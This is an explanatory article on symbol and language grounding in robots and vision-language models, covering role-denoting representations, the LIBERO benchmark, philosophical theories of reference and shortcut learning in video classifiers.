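# Grounding in artificial agents: representing how an activity looks and representing its objects and roles

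## Two ways to represent an activity

Grounding, in artificial intelligence and robotics, is the connection between a word or an internal symbol and the thing in the world that it is about. A robot that has to "put the cup to the left of the bowl" seems to need two such connections, one from "cup" to an object on the table and one from "bowl" to another. The thing that a word or phrase picks out on a given occasion is its referent, so the same sentence has different referents in another kitchen. Matuszek (2018), in *Grounded Language Learning*, describes the practical task as learning to interpret words by connecting them to what a robot perceives and does. Suglia, Konstas and Lemon (2023), in *Visually Grounded Language Learning*, trace this task to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can mean anything if only other symbols explain them.

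The robot can follow the instruction correctly in two ways. Suppose its training repeatedly included the same table, with the same cup and bowl, and each time a person steered the arm to pick up the cup and set it down just left of the bowl. The robot can learn to repeat that movement whenever it sees this table, and the cup will end up in the right place.

The other way is to work out what the sentence requires. The cup is the target object, which the robot has to move, reach or act on. The bowl is the reference object, which the sentence uses to describe a place. "Left of" specifies where the cup must end up relative to the bowl. A robot that represents both objects, their roles and this relation can plan a movement for a table it has never seen.

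On the familiar table, an observer couldn't tell which of the two representations the robot had used. But if the instruction changes to "put the bowl to the left of the cup", the robot has to move a different object, even though the table looks the same and the instruction contains the same words. A robot that has learned only what is usually done with this table will pick up the cup again.

### What the internal state varies with

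Every activity has a sensory profile, the pattern of sights, sounds, movements and surroundings that usually accompanies it. Frying, for example, usually comes with a pan, a hiss and a stirring hand. An agent whose internal state tracks this profile may recognise frying very reliably, which is enough for many purposes. An agent can also use a role-denoting representation, an internal state that stands for particular objects and the part each plays, and that changes when the objects swap parts.

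An agent can learn a representation of particular objects from sensory data alone, so the contrast here is not between raw sensation and symbols. In the approach that Matuszek describes, the meaning of "lemon" is a classifier, a function that accepts or rejects each object in view, and the word refers to whatever objects the classifier accepts. The positive training examples are the robot's sensor readings of objects that people have called a lemon. The robot learns only from words and sensor readings, yet it can pick the lemon out of a basket. An agent could learn roles from the same kind of data, for instance from many recordings in which the same two people take turns pushing each other.

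A symbol need not stand for any object. A programmer could store the label "Task 5" in the robot's memory and have it trigger the cup routine, even though no part of the label stands for the cup or the bowl.

So the place to look is what the internal state varies with, and this gives a criterion with two sides. Write h(x) for the part of the agent's internal state under test when the agent faces scene x. For h to count as role-denoting, two things must hold:

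- h(x) changes when the participants exchange roles and the look of the scene stays nearly the same;
- h(x) stays the same when the look changes and the roles do not.

Either test is easy to pass on its own. A stored copy of the camera image passes the first because it changes when two people exchange roles, but it changes just as readily when someone switches on a lamp. A state that never changes passes the second test but is useless. Real networks are noisy, so "stays the same" has to mean that a new look shifts h much less than an exchange of roles does. Since h is only part of the whole state, the agent may well keep a record of the kitchen elsewhere, which is fine.

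Suppose person A pushes person B in a kitchen, then B pushes A there, and they repeat both pushes on a football pitch.

| Scene | State that follows the sensory profile | Role-denoting state |
|---|---|---|
| A pushes B, kitchen | pushing, indoors, kitchen | A pushes, B gets pushed |
| B pushes A, kitchen | pushing, indoors, kitchen | B pushes, A gets pushed |
| A pushes B, pitch | pushing, outdoors, grass | A pushes, B gets pushed |
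| B pushes A, pitch | pushing, outdoors, grass | B pushes, A gets pushed |

The state in the middle column groups the four scenes by place, and the one on the right groups them by who does the pushing. An agent with only the middle column's state could recognise pushing every time without knowing whom to help up.

Even a well-made pair can confound role with position. If the one who pushes always stands on the left, a state that tracks position will look as if it tracks roles. *ROLECUE* (2026), a diagnostic for vision-language models (networks that take images and text and answer in text), controls for this. It contains 192 generated images of a person in a red shirt and a person in a blue shirt, engaged in one of twelve actions such as pushing, chasing or feeding. The images vary both which colour has the agent role (the one who acts, as against the patient role, the one acted on) and which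 side the agent is on. Human validators judged the roles in every image. The model has to decide whether a sentence fits the picture, and with variations in language, word order and other factors, there are 4,608 such decisions per model.

The roles are visible in those pictures. With the cup and the bowl, the sentence assigns the roles, which can't be determined from the table alone. The criterion works the same way in both cases, except that with an instruction the tester can swap the roles without changing the scene.

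### Naming, encoding and control

An agent can name an activity without encoding its roles, and can encode the roles without using them to control its actions, so it helps to distinguish these three abilities.

Naming the activity means getting from the scene to "pushing", while encoding its roles means that something inside the agent meets the two-sided criterion. *VALSE* (2021), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, tests these separately. One test replaces the verb in a true caption, so that a man who shouts at a woman becomes a man who smiles at her, and the model has to classify the new caption as false. The other swaps the participants, so that the woman shouts at the man. Because the true and false captions then contain the same words in a different order, a model can't tell them apart by which words are common in true captions.

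Models can be much better at recognizing an activity than at tracking who does what in it. *ActionLens* (2026) tests models on 6,701 questions, each about a different video clip. It reports that leading models often score above 80% on popular video benchmarks, which mostly measure whether a model can tell broadly what is happening. On *ActionLens* questions that require telling the actors apart, scores fell as low as 34%. These figures come from different sets of questions, so the gap between them is not a precise measure of the weakness. Models also did better on some other *ActionLens* questions, scoring near 70% on those about transitions over time and simultaneous actions. Still, if a model's state mostly followed the sensory profile, one would expect it to know what is going on but lose track of who is doing it.

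Control requires an agent that acts. In robotics, the relevant part is the policy, the learned function that turns observations and an instruction into actions. If the instruction names a different target object, the arm has to go to that object instead. It can fail to do so even when the policy encodes the new target. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) recovered the newly named object from robot policies with a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal states), but the arms mostly went to the old object.

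If exchanging the roles reliably redirects the arm, the network must encode the roles and pass that information to the actions. Finding the information in the network, however, does not show that it affects the arm. Naming is less closely tied to encoding and control, since an agent could keep perfect track of who pushed whom without having a word for pushing.

### How robot policies learn

Robot policies commonly learn by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, usually by steering the robot by remote control, and training adjusts the policy until its actions match the person's. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, use the simplest version, behavioural cloning, which minimises the sum over all recorded steps of

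ℒ(π(o₀, …, oₜ; T), aₜ)

where π is the policy, o₀ to oₜ are its observations so far, T is the task and aₜ is the action that the person took at that step. The loss ℒ grows as the policy's action departs from the person's. Only actions enter the comparison. A policy that repeats what the table usually calls for and a policy that works out the target object and the reference object get the same loss, as long as they produce the same movements on the recorded tables.

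Two kinds of robot policy recur in the recent literature. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model, already trained on web images and text, that developers train further to output robot actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, count RT-2, from 2023, as the first. A world-action model is trained to predict future observations as well as actions, and most current ones start from a network that generates video. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) distinguishes vision-language-action models, which map past observations and the instruction directly to the next actions, from world-action models, which also predict the states those actions will lead to.

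Kadam and Parsa expect the two to have different weaknesses. The vision-language-action model starts with a good deal of knowledge about words and objects but little about physics, and the reverse is true of the world-action model. Predicting the future does not necessarily require a policy to represent what each object is doing, because on a familiar table it can predict the next few frames from how things usually go there.

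### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence about robot policies comes from LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Kadam and Parsa describe it as the most widely reported benchmark for vision-language-action models. Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Each task has an English instruction and 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the arm.

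The tasks come in four suites. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks are to put a bowl on a plate, and the table holds two identical bowls that differ only in location. In LIBERO-Object, each of the ten tasks has a different object to pick up and put down. The ten tasks in LIBERO-Goal use the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in the goal, so looking at the table doesn't reveal which task the robot has been given. The fourth suite has a hundred tasks that mix these demands. Ten of them, which take many steps, form LIBERO-Long, and researchers usually report results on that set together with the three small suites.

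The simulator determines success by checking whether logical conditions such as On(A, B) or In(A, B) hold in the state of the world. Order matters in these conditions, since On(bowl, plate) and On(plate, bowl) describe different arrangements. The checker therefore has a description of each task in terms of objects and roles. The policy can succeed without such a description, because replaying a movement will satisfy the condition if the objects are where they usually are.

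In LIBERO they generally are. Liu and colleagues print the full scene file for one task, "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". The bowl starts somewhere in a square 0.05 wide in the simulator's coordinates, and a plate starts in another square of the same size, centred 0.25 away. The bowl and the plate never trade places. The standard test, as *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes it, runs each of 40 tasks from 50 starting states, for 2,000 attempts in all. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, compared the test tasks with the training tasks and found the same instruction, surroundings, objects and goal, with only slight shifts in where the objects start. This similarity makes sense for studying lifelong learning, where the question is whether the robot can still do the old tasks, but it makes the test a poor measure of whether a policy has understood an instruction.

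Liu and colleagues found early evidence of the problem when they trained the same learner on LIBERO-Long with four different task encodings. Three came from language models that had processed the instruction, and the fourth came from a bare string such as "Task 5". They found no statistically significant difference, which they explained by saying that the encoded sentences only distinguished the tasks from one another, as a number would. Although these policies were small by today's standards and a vision-language-action model starts with far more knowledge of language, the benchmark did not require the learner to connect the word "bowl" to an object.

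Zhou and colleagues later observed the first of the robot's two ways of representing an activity. They took a bottle of salad dressing off the table and told the robot to pick it up and put it in the basket. The arm reached for the bottle's usual spot and closed its gripper there, although the bottle was gone.

High scores on standard LIBERO are now routine. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) treats it as a test on the training distribution, on which strong policies exceed 95%, and *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 99.0% for its own model. That model is also much less brittle than the models that grasped at missing bottles. Without further training, it completed 82.5% of the 10,030 attempts in LIBERO-Plus, a variant that changes the camera angle, lighting, object layout and wording, among other things. It completed 84.5% of the attempts in which the layout changed. A policy that could only replay fixed movements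 would probably do much worse. However, these results address only one side of the two-sided criterion, in which the look changes and the task stays the same. Testing the other side requires keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object.

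## When an internal state refers to an object

The two-sided criterion concerns what an internal state varies with. Many philosophers doubt that such variation is enough to make the state about anything. The mercury level in a thermometer varies with the temperature, but the thermometer has no beliefs about temperature. And when someone takes a cup away from in front of a robot, the patch of colour that the cup made in the camera image disappears too, so a state that changes at that moment could be about the cup or the patch.

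### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) illustrates the problem with someone who has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on what they know of the world, much as cryptologists do when they decipher ancient scripts. A person with no first language would only go from one entry to another, without ever learning what the words mean. Harnad thought that a computer that handles symbols purely by their shape is in the same position, and that giving it the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

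Harnad's solution grounds symbols in two kinds of non-symbolic representation. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of the pattern that an object casts on the senses, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. An agent can judge how alike two horses look by comparing these copies, but it can't yet tell that either is a horse, because horse shapes shade into mule and donkey shapes. To identify a horse, it needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever the agent might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples, with feedback about their names. The agent can then combine names to learn new categories. If it recognises horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could identify its first zebra on sight.

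Does this achieve reference, or does it only sort things by how they look? Harnad thought that, in the lower layers, an icon no more means a horse than a camera image does, and that category names are "just an inert taxonomy" until they are combined into propositions. But combining names can't connect them to objects if they weren't already connected. If "horse" stood only for horse-shaped patterns on the retina, then "zebra", built from "horse" and "stripes", would stand only for striped horse-shaped patterns.

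In a footnote, Harnad borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people first gave the name "gold" to fool's gold and only later found the features that separate the two. Harnad thinks "gold" would still have been the right word for what they had been trying to pick out. That seems right, but their feature detectors had accepted fool's gold, so something other than the detectors must have determined what they were trying to pick out.

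A category is also too general to single out one object. A bowl detector responds the same way to both of the identical bowls in LIBERO-Spatial, so the robot needs another way to keep track of one of them, such as the pointers to individual objects that psychologists call visual indexes.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) conclude that Harnad did not solve his own problem. He linked words to sensory representations, which they call sensorimotor grounding, but the problem requires referential grounding, a link from a representation to the thing itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that Harnad did not solve the problem, but holds that it is still unsolved. The criticism is a little harsh, since Harnad did describe a causal chain from the object through the senses to the internal state. However, he didn't explain why the state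 should be about the object.

### What a state reliably varies with

The simplest answer is that a state means whatever it reliably varies with. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave this idea a formal version in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, within a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X allows one to predict x well in E. Armstrong suggested two measures of "well". One is a low conditional entropy H(x|X), the uncertainty about x that remains once one knows X. The other is a high mutual information, the uncertainty that X removes:

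I(X; x) = H(x) − H(x|X)

What an internal state refers to depends heavily on E. Armstrong's example is a network that learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well, so within those pictures there is no answer to which one it stands for. A picture of a white cat would distinguish the two. His other example is a thermostat whose internal variable tracks both the room's temperature and the current in a wire. If the sensor is left in the sun, the variable no longer matches the room's temperature but still matches the current, so Armstrong thinks "measuring current" describes the thermostat better.

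The same arithmetic works for the cup. Suppose a state is on whenever a cup-shaped patch appears in the camera image, and half of the familiar tables have a cup while the rest are empty. Knowing the state removes one bit of uncertainty about the patch and one bit about the cup, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Now suppose a wider E in which a quarter of the tables have a cup, a quarter have a photograph that makes the same patch, and half are empty. Knowing the state still removes one bit of uncertainty about the patch, but only roughly 0.31 bits about the cup.

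Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, therefore asked what an agent's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, instead of whether they are well grounded. The two-sided criterion is also correlational. It tests whether the state correlates with roles or with looks in an E chosen so that the two do not match.

However, Armstrong himself points out that if an agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold, an observer could treat the pair as a single symbol for "cold" and correctly predict the temperature from it, even though the agent has no such symbol. A researcher who decodes the target object from a robot's network could likewise attribute to the robot a symbol it doesn't have.

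### Fox or dog, cup or pattern

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the disjunction problem to argue that theories of this kind struggle to explain error, which a representation should be capable of. Suppose that foxes usually trigger a certain state in a hen, and that a dog at dusk sometimes triggers it too. We would want to say that the dog fooled the hen. But the state reliably varies with foxes or dogs at dusk, so if it means what it varies with, the hen was right both times.

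Armstrong could limit E to daylight, when only foxes trigger the state, and treat the response to the dog as an error outside those limits. But choosing daylight already assumes that the state is about foxes. In *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019), he suggests weighting environments by their probability, with a prior that favours simple ones. That would help rank agents by how widely their states remain reliable, but it wouldn't identify when a particular response is a mistake.

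The robot that reached for the missing salad dressing poses the same puzzle. Its failed grasp doesn't show whether it had an incorrect state that stood for the bottle or only a correct one that stood for this kind of table.

The proximal-distal problem is how to decide which cause in a causal chain an internal state refers to. Light from a cup makes a pattern on the sensor of a robot's camera, and the pattern changes the robot's state. The pattern is the proximal (near) cause and the cup is the distal (far) one. Since the state varies with the cup only by varying with the pattern, why say that it is about the cup rather than the pattern?

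Mutual information makes the problem worse. If everything that the state carries about the cup came in through the sensors, a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, guarantees that

I(X; cup) ≤ I(X; pattern)

where "pattern" covers everything that the sensors have registered so far. So the cup can never win. Conditional entropy seems kinder to the cup, because a state that only answers "is there a cup?" leaves most of the pixels open. But one can always describe the pattern more coarsely, as "one of the patterns that turn this state on". In a network without random noise, the state predicts that perfectly.

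This philosophical distinction matches the difference between the robot's two ways of representing an activity. States that follow the sensory profile represent sensory patterns, while a role-denoting representation has to refer to the cup and the bowl that cause some of those patterns. Correlation alone can't prove that any robot has a representation of the second kind, because some description in terms of patterns will always fit at least as well.

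In the 1980s, Fred Dretske suggested what might justify saying that an internal state refers to a cup rather than to the sensory patterns the cup produces. If an agent can detect a cup from above, from the side and by touch, no single pattern goes with the state. One could still list all the patterns, but an agent that keeps learning new ways to detect cups keeps lengthening the list, and the cup is the only thing the entries have in common. This is a good reason to care whether the state still responds to the cup under a new lamp or from a new camera angle. Such evidence comes in degrees, and a robot with one fixed camera and one familiar table provides almost none.

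### Function, prediction and role

Dretske and another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, developed teleological theories, on which a state means what evolution or learning gave it the function of tracking. For Dretske, a state comes to mean "fox" if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated foxes. For Millikan, the meaning depends on how the rest of the animal uses the state. The state means whatever had to be true for the resulting behaviour to succeed in the past. If running away helped hens because there was a fox, the state that makes them run means "fox", and it is false when a dog triggers it at dusk. Teleological theories can therefore explain error, which theories based only on correlation can't.

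The weakest step is inferring one definite function from a state's history. Frogs snap at flies and also at small dark pellets. If nearly every small dark moving thing in frogs' evolutionary past was a fly, selection favoured catching small dark moving things as much as catching flies. Millikan would say that the frog's state means food, since only food kept frogs alive, but a scientist studying the frog's eye may well prefer "small dark thing". Robots have the same problem. If the bowl always starts in the same small square, training that favours a state for tracking the bowl favours it just as much for tracking the square.

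In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière are hopeful about vision-language-action models because the training couples perception, action and success. They think at least some internal states survive this training because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world. (In their view, attaching a ready-made language model to a robot's body would achieve nothing by itself.) With behavioural cloning, however, whether the bowl reaches the plate does not directly affect the loss. The training is linked to success indirectly, because the demonstrator was trying to get the bowl there.

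In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak objected that the internal states of an ordinary feedback controller, such as an oven thermostat, are also there because they guide successful behaviour. A defender of the theory could accept without contradiction that the thermostat represents the temperature, but that would make having a representation a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

Roy (2005), in *Semiotic Schemas*, offered a definition for robots that looks forward as well as back. An agent has a grounded belief that a particular cup is on the table if two things hold:

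- that cup caused the belief, through light, touch or some other physical process;
- the belief supports predictions about the cup, given what the agent might do.

Roy added the requirement of prediction because he thought that causal accounts like Harnad's, and his own earlier work, didn't explain what interprets an internal state. A picture in the head needs an interpreter, and the interpreter seems to need another picture. An agent that turns its beliefs into predictions and checks them against what it senses next doesn't need an inner interpreter.

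Roy calls the structures that hold these beliefs schemas. They link sensor readings to probability distributions over further readings, to categories such as "square", and to actions that succeed or fail. His robot Ripley, an arm with cameras and touch sensors at its gripper, kept a model of the objects on its table. It could look away, look back and match what it saw to the objects in its model. Roy's group designed much of this structure by hand, which his definition allows as long as the robot itself forms, checks and updates the beliefs.

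Ripley could check such predictions only against its sensations, and a prediction about sensations need not be about a cup. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything millions of people sense and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to continue the recordings. The network would predict very well what a person sees and feels when reaching for a cup. They argue that this alone wouldn't make its states refer to cups. World-action models learn from similar data, on a far smaller scale.

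Roy can answer that the imaginary network fails his definition because it never acts and no cup in front of it causes its states. For a real robot, the most informative predictions are about actions it hasn't tried before, such as pushing this cup behind a box and looking for it from the other side. A robot that predicts the results correctly probably isn't just replaying the usual order of camera frames.

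Conceptual-role theories hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states rather than from a link to an object. A state means "left of", for instance, partly because it leads from "the cup is left of the bowl" to "the bowl is right of the cup". This works well for "and" and "or", which seem to have no meaning beyond their role in reasoning. It works less well for the spatial words a robot uses to place things. If a small network of these words were reversed, so that the state for "left" went with everything on the right and vice versa, every inference would still hold, but the robot would put the cup on the wrong side of the bowl. Adding facts to the network, such as that most people are right-handed, would block this reversal. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, however, that indefinitely many coherent networks are possible, and that something outside the network has to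 determine which one fits the actual world.

### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model trained only on text is about as close as engineers have come to Harnad's learner with the dictionary. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared such a model to a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts answering in their place. It can use the signal for "coconut" fluently without having encountered a coconut.

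Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can still refer, and they argue from three premises. The first is a teleological theory, on which a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning favoured it for doing so. The second is that text carries information about the world because people in contact with the world wrote it. Most people know about enriched uranium only second-hand, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. The third is that developers fine-tune chatbots on human ratings that reward truthful answers, so the training favours states that represent the world accurately.

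The premise about ratings is the weakest. Raters can only reward what they believe, so if most of them share a mistake, the training favours it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, which also works within the teleological account, makes this kind of objection. It concludes that states in a model trained only to predict text represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. This is the proximal-distal problem again, with the rater's opinion in place of the pattern on the sensor. Coelho Mollo and Millière have a more tentative argument that doesn't depend on human opinion. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that encode the position on the board and affect which moves it outputs, because tracking the board helps with the prediction itself. They expect this mainly in domains with strict formal rules,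 which don't include a kitchen table.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), begin with words, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière begin with internal states. They draw on the externalist tradition of Kripke and Hilary Putnam, which holds that a word's reference depends more on the history of its use than on what the speaker knows. Someone who believes only falsehoods about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by using a name that traces back to him through other speakers. They argue that the words in a model's training text have such histories, and that the model's own words can inherit them. This inheritance is doubtful because a person who picks up a name normally intends to use it as others do, and it isn't obvious that a language model has this intention or can refer without it.

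Even if the argument succeeds, it solves only part of the robot's problem. The word "cup" might refer to cups in general because of how people have used it, but "the cup" in an instruction has to refer to one particular object on the table, and nothing written before the robot arrived can determine which one.

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) takes the conceptual-role view. It argues that meaning comes from the relations among internal states, that language models probably capture important parts of these relations, and that words can have meaning without a referent. Many people would accept the last claim for a word like "unicorn", but it doesn't follow that "cup" needs no referent when someone wants a particular cup moved. The conclusion is of limited use for a robot, which needs reference to determine which object to move.

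The evidence for the relations themselves is good. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, GPT-3 was given a few examples that matched words such as "left" to positions in a grid made of text characters. It then applied spatial words that the examples hadn't covered, even in rotated grids. Other researchers found that simple linear mappings connect the internal spaces of text-only models to those of image-only models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) discusses Søgaard's proposal that such shared structure, if real, would offer a solution to the symbol grounding problem. But a match between a text model and an image model only relates two sets of representations to each other. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that mappings which preserve structure are easy to find between almost any two domains, so a mapping can contribute to reference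 but can't establish it alone.

### Evidence that the robot represents the cup

These theories direct a tester to different places.

| Theory | Evidence that a state represents the cup |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The state follows the cup across new tables, lights and camera angles, and stays off for a photograph of a cup |
| Function | Training separated the cup from its usual spot, and favoured the state because it tracked the cup |
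| Roy's schemas | This cup caused the state, and the state supports correct predictions about pushing, lifting or hiding it |
| Conceptual role | The state supports the right inferences, such as from "the cup is on the plate" to "the plate is under the cup" |
| History of use | The word "cup" reached the robot through people who used it for cups |

These theories can disagree about what the same robot's internal states refer to. On a teleological theory, the states of two identical networks could differ in meaning if the networks had different training histories, and no behavioural test would reveal the difference. One would have to examine the training data, and LIBERO's nearly fixed layouts give little reason to think that a network trained on them has states that refer to objects.

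Coelho Mollo and Millière also expect a good theory of content for neural networks to help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a state. This suggests an experiment with the robot. If a state represents the cup as the target object, replacing it with the state that represents the bowl should make the arm move to the bowl, even though the table and the instruction are unchanged.

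## Recognising an activity by its sensory profile

Replacing the state for the cup with the state for the bowl makes sense only if the network has such states. A network that learns to name activities may never develop them, because it can often identify an activity from its sensory profile alone. Video classifiers, which assign an activity label to a clip, show how this happens.

### How a pool comes to mean "swimming"

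The input is a short clip, which reaches the network as a block of numbers for the colour of every pixel in every frame. The output is a score z(k) for each label k on a fixed list. Kinetics, a dataset that many of these studies use, has 400 labels, such as "playing violin", and about 240,000 training clips. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

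and training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a clip whose correct label is y, that loss is

ℒ = −ln p(y)

As with behavioural cloning, the loss depends only on the network's output, so it falls by the same amount whether the network relied on the swimmer's strokes or on the blue water.

Suppose 1,000 training clips show a swimming pool. In 990 of them someone swims, and in the other ten people play football beside the water. A network that assigns equal probability to each of 400 labels has a loss of ln 400, or about 5.99, per clip. If it learns only to assign probability 0.99 to swimming and 0.01 to football whenever it detects a pool, its average loss on these clips drops to about 0.056. Learning to recognise what the people are doing could reduce the loss by at most another 0.056, less than 1% of the original loss.

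The learning signal also fades. Training raises the score of the correct label in proportion to 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives that label. On a swimming clip, 1 − p(y) is nearly 1 at the start of training and only 0.01 once the network relies on the pool. The ten football clips still produce large corrections, but a big network can memorise all ten.

In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020) used handwritten digits to measure how many exceptions a network needs before it learns the real cue. They gave each digit a usual background colour and varied how often the training images kept to it. They then tested the network on digits with random background colours, where guessing scores 10%.

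| Training images with the digit's usual colour | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% |

The network scored 100% in all four cases on test images with the same colour pattern as the training images. The usual test, which draws training and test examples from one source, would therefore not have revealed the problem. Digits are much easier to learn than human movement, so a video classifier may well need more than one exception in a hundred examples.

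### Mimed actions

In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) first tested how well activities in Kinetics can be recognised from their surroundings. They painted a grey box over every person that a detector found and trained a network on what was left. This network had hardly seen a person in training, yet it scored 65.7% on ordinary clips, against 74.5% for the same kind of network trained normally. Masking improved accuracy on some labels, such as "driving tractor", which rose from 68.1% to 76.6%. The grey boxes still showed where people were and roughly how they moved, so the surroundings can't explain the whole score, but they probably explain most of it.

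The two researchers then collected clips that show an activity's movement but mostly lack its usual objects or place. They searched YouTube in several languages for words such as "miming" and "invisible", watched hours of video, and kept 713 clips in which a human observer could recognise one of 50 Kinetics activities. In one clip, footballers celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl, and a standard network labelled it "shooting goal". In another, someone plays an imaginary piano on a table with a cloth over it, and the network labelled it as a massage.

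The network that had scored 74.5% on Kinetics scored 8.6% on these clips. A network that received only optical flow, a record of how each part of the image moves between frames, scored 11.8%. A network that used features from a body-pose detector scored highest, at 14.2%, though it had scored only 32.8% on Kinetics.

The missing objects explain only part of this drop. The networks had to choose among all 400 labels, some of which differ only in what a person is eating, and the pose network scored 25.1% when it had to learn only the 50 relevant labels. Professional mimes also exaggerate, and the pose network did much worse on them than on other people. Comparing the mimed activities with each other is more informative. For activities that normally involve a large object, such as archery, the colour network scored 6.7% and the pose network 17.5%. For activities with a small object or none,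 the colour network scored 11.2% and the pose network 9.0%. The colour network seems to have learned to recognise activities like archery by the object rather than the person.

A network can fail to use motion even if its design allows it to. Bahng and colleagues compared, on ten activities, a network that processes several frames together with one that processes each frame separately. The first scored 54.5% on Kinetics and the second 50.7%. On the mimed clips, where motion should matter most, they scored 18.9% and 18.4%.

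Their remedy, ReBias, trains both networks together and penalises the multi-frame network for producing features that depend statistically on those of the single-frame network. With f for the multi-frame network and g for the single-frame one, the training looks for the f that minimises

ℒ(f) + λ · max over g of [HSIC(f, g) − λ′ · ℒ(g)]

where λ and λ′ are weights and HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence. The term −λ′ · ℒ(g) keeps g good at the task, so that it really does pick up the cues that a single frame offers, and f has to find others. ReBias raised the score on the mimed clips from 18.9% to 22.4% without lowering the Kinetics score. That is an improvement, but the network still got more than three quarters of the mimed clips wrong.

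### Newer models and old backgrounds

Vision-language models have seen far more varied data than these classifiers, but they rely only somewhat less on the background. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used clips that paste a person doing one activity onto the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. InternVL3-78B, a model with 78 billion parameters, had five options: the person's activity, the activity that goes with the background, and three random ones. It chose the person's activity 45.73% of the time and the background's 48.39%.

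The larger model chose one of the three random options less than 6% of the time, so it seems to have detected both activities but had trouble choosing between them. The smaller InternVL3-8B chose the background almost equally often but made more random errors, so the larger model was better only at recognising the person's activity. Giving the model more frames, however, reduced background answers.

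The backgrounds that mislead most are those closely tied to one activity, as the loss would lead one to expect. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89.09% of the clips with a weather-forecast background, regardless of who was in front of it or what they were doing. It never answered "playing clarinet" for clips with a background from that activity, since people play the clarinet in all sorts of places.

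The background also helps identify activities in ordinary videos. A classifier's accuracy on 50 Kinetics activities fell from 49.93% to 23.46% when Zhou and colleagues removed the background. Some of a model's reliance on the background comes from how it interprets the question. Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person reduced the share of answers based on the background by 4.75 points, and instructions found by automated search reduced it by up to 9.85 points.

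Pasted clips look odd, and that alone could confuse a model. Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, avoided this problem by recording the movements of two actors and transferring them to animated characters, so that the same movement could appear on any background. Choosing from four options, people recognised 99.6% of the 86 mimed actions on a blank background, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, recognised 52.3%. A matching background raised the model's score to 68.6%, and a misleading one lowered it to 37.2%. People scored above 98% in every condition. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may well have narrowed the gap.

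But even a perfect score on mimed actions wouldn't show that a model represents roles, because the bowing arm is as much a part of the sensory profile of violin playing as the concert hall is. A model that attends to bodies instead of backgrounds has a better profile of the activity, but it could still fail to tell who is pushing whom.

### Recognising an action without recognising the objects

One can also describe an action by how objects touch and move relative to one another, without recording what they are. For *Human and Machine Action Prediction Independent of Object Information*, Ziaeetabar, Pomp and colleagues (2020) recorded ten manipulations in virtual reality, including cutting, stirring, pushing and putting one thing on top of another. They replaced every object with a plain cube, and the hand with a red one, so that participants could not infer cutting from the sight of a knife.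 The 49 participants still usually recognised the action well before it ended.

The study also tested a program that describes each action as a table. The table has places for the hand, the ground and up to three other objects, which the program numbers in the order in which they first start or stop touching something. Five places make ten pairs, and each pair gets three rows:

- whether the two objects touch;
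- where one is relative to the other, such as above or inside;
- how they move relative to each other, such as together or apart.

A new column begins whenever any of these 30 entries changes. When someone puts one cube on another, for example, the hand touches object 1, the two move together, object 1 comes to rest on object 2, and the hand leaves. Cubes that take no part never get a number, so the program ignores them.

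The program compares the columns so far with examples of each action and makes its prediction once they clearly match only one. If that happens at column c out of N, the predictive power is

P = (1 − c/N) × 100%

Cutting has 13 columns and the program recognised it at the fifth, so P is about 62%. Participants needed just over six columns on average, which gives a P of about 52%. Across all ten actions, the program averaged 45.6% and the participants 37%. The comparison favours the program slightly, because it received the exact positions of the cubes and didn't have to press a button.

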